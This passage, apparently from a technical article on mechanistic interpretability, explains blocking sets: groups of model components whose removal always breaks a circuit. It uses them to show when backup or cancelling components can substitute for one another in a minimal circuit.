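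One way around this is to report which components would break the output if removed, as well as which are enough to preserve it. Hadad and colleagues define a *blocking set* as a group of components such that any circuit containing none of them fails. They prove that, if adding components never makes a valid circuit invalid, the smallest valid circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. Mechanistic faithfulness meets this condition because marking more components as important leaves the adversary fewer to remove.

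In the cancelling pair, A and B are each a blocking set, so a circuit must include both. In the backup pair, the only blocking set is C and D together, so a circuit needs just one of them. If the smallest circuit includes C, it leaves out D, but the blocking set shows that D can substitute for C. Listing every blocking set would be practical for a group of 12 neurons, but not for the roughly 10,000 subcomponents that VPD uses.
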